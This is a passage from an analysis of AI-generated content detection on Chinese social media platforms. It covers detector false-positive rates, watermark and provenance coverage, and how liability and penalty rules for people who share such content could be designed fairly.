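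The true share of AI-made videos may lie between the two columns. Guangming Daily's *《中国网络视听发展研究报告(2026)》出炉* (2026) reports that AI generated more than 2 billion videos and audio items in China in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. That is about 4 percent of 130 million. At that share, 80 percent of the flags would be correct. This is only a rough check, since the total includes audio and people don't post everything they generate.

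Even this detector wrongly flags more than a million videos a day. By comparison, OCPL reports that one Chinese enforcement campaign cleared 960,000 items of all kinds in two months.

### Correct flags on people who did not know

Some of the correct flags fall on people who did not know that the videos they shared were AI-made. Nobody has measured how many, but suppose these people posted a fifth of the AI-made videos that the detector catches. If 10 percent of uploads are AI-made, the detector flags 2.34 million of their videos a day, in addition to the 1.17 million wrong flags. Together, these make up 27 percent of all flags. If 1 percent of uploads are AI-made, the share rises to 62 percent.

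Under strict liability, an appeal can help only people whose footage is real. The person who reposted the flood clip will lose, because the clip was correctly flagged as AI-generated. Under a knowledge rule both can win, but the reviewer has to decide what the poster knew, which is harder than deciding whether the footage is real.

Suppose 10 percent of uploads are AI-made, 5 percent of flags lead to an appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes. Platforms would then receive about 640,000 appeals a day and need some 13,400 full-time reviewers. If they had to investigate what each flagged uploader knew before penalising them, at half an hour per flag, they would need about 800,000 reviewers. A knowledge rule is practical at this scale only if platforms penalise few people or collect most of the evidence automatically.

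Reviewers also need information beyond the video itself. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, asked 225 people, including 13 AI specialists, to judge 22 short clips. Participants were right 55 percent of the time, about as often as if they had called every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the undergraduates. Having a second person watch the same clip is therefore a poor safeguard. Information about who filmed it, or a copy of the original file, would be more useful.

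### Measured accuracy

Real detectors do much worse than the assumed one on reposted videos. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, all compressed the way social media platforms do it. About 70 percent of the videos were made or altered with recent AI tools. When they set each detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos, the best caught only 14.1 percent of the fakes.

A less cautious detector setting catches more fakes but also flags far more real videos. At its normal setting, the D3 detector caught 74 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 44 percent of real videos. If 10 percent of China's video uploads were AI-made, D3 would wrongly flag about 51 million real videos a day at that setting.

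Detectors are less accurate on videos from new generators and on compressed videos. Liu and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a random fake video a higher score than a random real one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. One detector fell from 74 to 63 percent on newer and different content before any compression. Another fell from 93 to about 50 percent within five rounds of compression.

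Detectors also miss many generated videos of disasters. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested AI models trained to spot generated video. On average, they recognised 70.5 percent of crisis clips generated from a text prompt, but only 28.3 percent of those generated from a given first and last frame.

These were research detectors, and a platform could train a better one on its own uploads. Some results for still images are much stronger. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines several detectors, was tested on images from the internet and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI-made and real images) of 96.8 percent.

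Detectors that score well on one collection of images often do worse on another. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. One detector averaged 95 percent balanced accuracy on eight older collections but 61 percent on this one. The best of the 24 systems tested was a general-purpose model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which caught 60 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.57 percent of the photographs. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also finds that a widely used collection overstates how well detectors work in practice, and warns that a false accusation can harm someone.

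Combining detectors can reduce wrong flags. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested four detectors and a watermark check on 200 images from a new OpenAI generator and 200 real photographs. When a flag from any one of the five methods was enough to count an image as AI-made, they caught 98 percent of the AI images but wrongly flagged 28 percent of the photographs. Requiring two methods to agree caught 91.5 percent and cut wrong flags to 2 percent. The commercial detector Hive alone caught 84 percent and flagged none of the photographs, but because there were only 200 photographs, its true rate of wrong flags could be as high as 1.8 percent. The photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones had AI editing tools, so they were probably easier to recognise as real than today's pictures.

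The next table puts these results into the formula.

| Detector and test | AI content caught | Real content wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 10% is AI-made | If 1% is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 90% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Best on reposted videos (Liu and colleagues) | 14.1% | 1% | 61% | 12% |
| Gemini on circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.57% | 81% | 28% |
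| Average of ten specialised image detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 21% | 2% |
| *HEDGE*, if its errors are evenly divided | 96.8% | 3.2% | 77% | 23% |
| Two methods agree (Ali) | 91.5% | 2% | 84% | 32% |

When AI content is rare, a detector's rate of wrong flags matters more than its overall accuracy. *HEDGE* catches more AI images than the assumed detector, but its flags would be less reliable because it wrongly flags about three times as many real images. If 1 percent of content were AI-made, less than a third of any measured detector's flags would be correct. Such flags may be reliable enough to justify a cautious label, but not a fine.

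### Partly edited images

OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91 percent on fully AI-made images and only 55 percent when AI had changed part of a real one. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) gives the same figures for Hive, but both are for partly edited images. Hive scored 91 percent when the editing software had subtly altered the whole picture, including the parts that looked unchanged, and 55 percent when the unedited parts were identical to the original. It apparently responded more to a side effect of the editing than to what AI had added.

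That side effect can also make detectors flag real photographs as fake. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real pictures through one component of an AI image generator without adding invented content, and one detector flagged 91 percent of them. Photographers on Meta's platforms complained of a similar problem with labels based on metadata.

In a separate test, *FragFake* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Hive recognised 55 of 100 partly edited images. Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited pictures with their originals, and in 17 of the pairs most of the 24 systems classified both versions as real. Someone who photographs a dry street and uses AI to add a flood may therefore be harder to catch than someone who generates the whole scene.

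### Who gets the wrong flags

OCPL notes that detectors can have higher false-positive rates for certain groups, but these studies compare types of content rather than groups of people. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who report that camera flaws, such as blur while the lens refocuses or grain in low light, can resemble traces of AI and cause false positives.

A person filming a flood at night on a cheap phone is likely to produce these flaws. If people with poor equipment are wrongly flagged more often, strict liability would penalise them more often even if they are just as careful. A platform could check for this by comparing successful appeals across phone models, languages and regions, but it would have to allow for differences in who appeals.

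### How far markings replace guesswork

A platform has much less need to guess whether content is AI-generated when it can read a marking in it. Ali found OpenAI's SynthID watermark in none of the 200 real photographs. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. YouTube labelled only about half of the AI content in the audit overall, so correct labelling depends heavily on whether the generator and the platform use compatible markings.

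Ali's test also shows that watermarks survive reposting better than metadata. The AI images came from X, which removes metadata on upload, so none had any left, but 36 still had a readable watermark. All 36 were posted on or after 25 April 2026, when OpenAI seems to have started adding the watermark, and they make up 65 percent of the 55 AI images posted from that date. The watermark's survival rate may be higher, because OpenAI may not yet have been marking every image.

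Text is harder to mark. *Watermarking* (2026) notes that a short passage carries less evidence than a long one and that editing weakens the signal. For audits under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, it proposes separate limits on wrongly attributing text to an AI system and on wrongly clearing AI-generated text. Separate limits would stop a provider from hiding many false accusations behind a good average.

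Suppose 1 percent of China's uploads are AI-made and half of those have a readable marking. Platforms can use the markings to label 650,000 videos a day with very few mistakes. If they run the assumed detector on everything else, it catches another 585,000 AI videos but still wrongly flags 1.29 million others. Only 31 percent of its flags are right, down from 48 percent, because platforms have already labeled half of the AI videos from their markings. Platforms should therefore trust a detector's flags on the remaining videos less as marking improves.

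Platforms that relied on markings alone would avoid nearly all the wrong flags but miss half the AI videos. China's separate labels for "confirmed" and "suspected" AI content are a sensible compromise, as long as platforms don't attach the same penalty to both.

A missing marking proves very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes signed metadata as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a missing provenance record could count as suspicious only if people also attached records to real content. That would put the burden of proof on anyone whose camera doesn't create them. An intact record doesn't prove that a scene is real either, because the C2PA standard was not designed to establish authenticity, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026).

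Coverage will also have gaps. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that clips from Sora and Veo, foreign generators outside China's marking rules, are popular on Chinese social media. People who want to check a clip themselves have limited tools. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies, and fooled five of the six.

### Creating evidence of knowledge

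Markings don't show whether a sharer knew that content was AI-generated, but platforms can make this knowledge easier to prove by asking sharers whether the content is AI-generated, or telling them that it is, and keeping a record.

Upload declarations are the cheapest method because software can ask everyone, but their value depends on the question. Someone who answers "No" when asked whether the flood clip is AI-made may honestly believe it, so a false answer doesn't prove that they knew. But everyone knows whether they filmed a video themselves. According to Xinhua, China's form has a "reposted content" option and reserves "no label required" for recordings of real life. A person who downloads the clip and claims to have filmed it has lied about its source, even if they believe the flood happened. A regulator could penalise that lie without proving anything about AI.

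Declarations don't help with older videos, which Chinese platforms must also review to add or correct labels, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026). Someone who posted before the declaration form existed made no declaration, so a corrected label is not evidence against them.

A notice to the sharer can be stronger evidence of knowledge, depending on its basis. If only 1 percent of uploads are AI-made, a notice based on the best video detector that Liu and colleagues tested would be right about one time in eight. Ignoring such a notice does not show that the sharer knew the video was AI-made, particularly if they filmed it themselves. A notice that identifies a watermark or links to a fact check is much better evidence. Platforms should therefore record the reason for each notice and any reply, not just that they sent it.

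A warning before posting can stop a fake from spreading at all, and someone who reads a well-founded warning and posts anyway has knowingly taken a risk, which is close to recklessness. But the platform has only seconds to decide whether to warn, so no person can check the warning first. With the assumed detector, more than a million people a day would be warned about a real video. Some would give up on sharing useful footage, and others would learn to click through every warning, which would make posting after a warning weaker evidence that they knew the risk.

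Because labeling a clip requires no proof that the uploader knew it was AI-generated, a record of a notice or warning matters mainly for judging what the uploader does next, such as uploading the same clip to a second account without the label.

Escalating penalties let platforms reserve investigations for users who repeatedly break the rule. Xiaohongshu announced in February 2026 that it would limit the reach of AI content that users had not labelled, after complaints about realistic videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 (Dou (2026), in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Suspensions normally come later, so a user wrongly penalized at the first step loses some of their audience but keeps their account.

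Counting flags is a poor way to identify repeat offenders, however. Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three flags in a month, and its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of real videos at random. Someone who posts ten real videos a month has about a one in 9,000 chance of being suspended. The volunteer with the local weather page, who posts ten real videos a day, has a 58 percent chance. In practice the errors are not random, so a person whose camera produces misleading flaws may collect wrong flags much faster.

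A fairer rule would count a violation only if the platform had confirmed it from a marking or other strong evidence, and had already told the user about an earlier violation and given them a chance to dispute it. The platform could also consider the share of a person's posts that are violations, not only the number. The volunteer might still get several labels in a busy month, but would lose the account only after ignoring warnings that were probably right.
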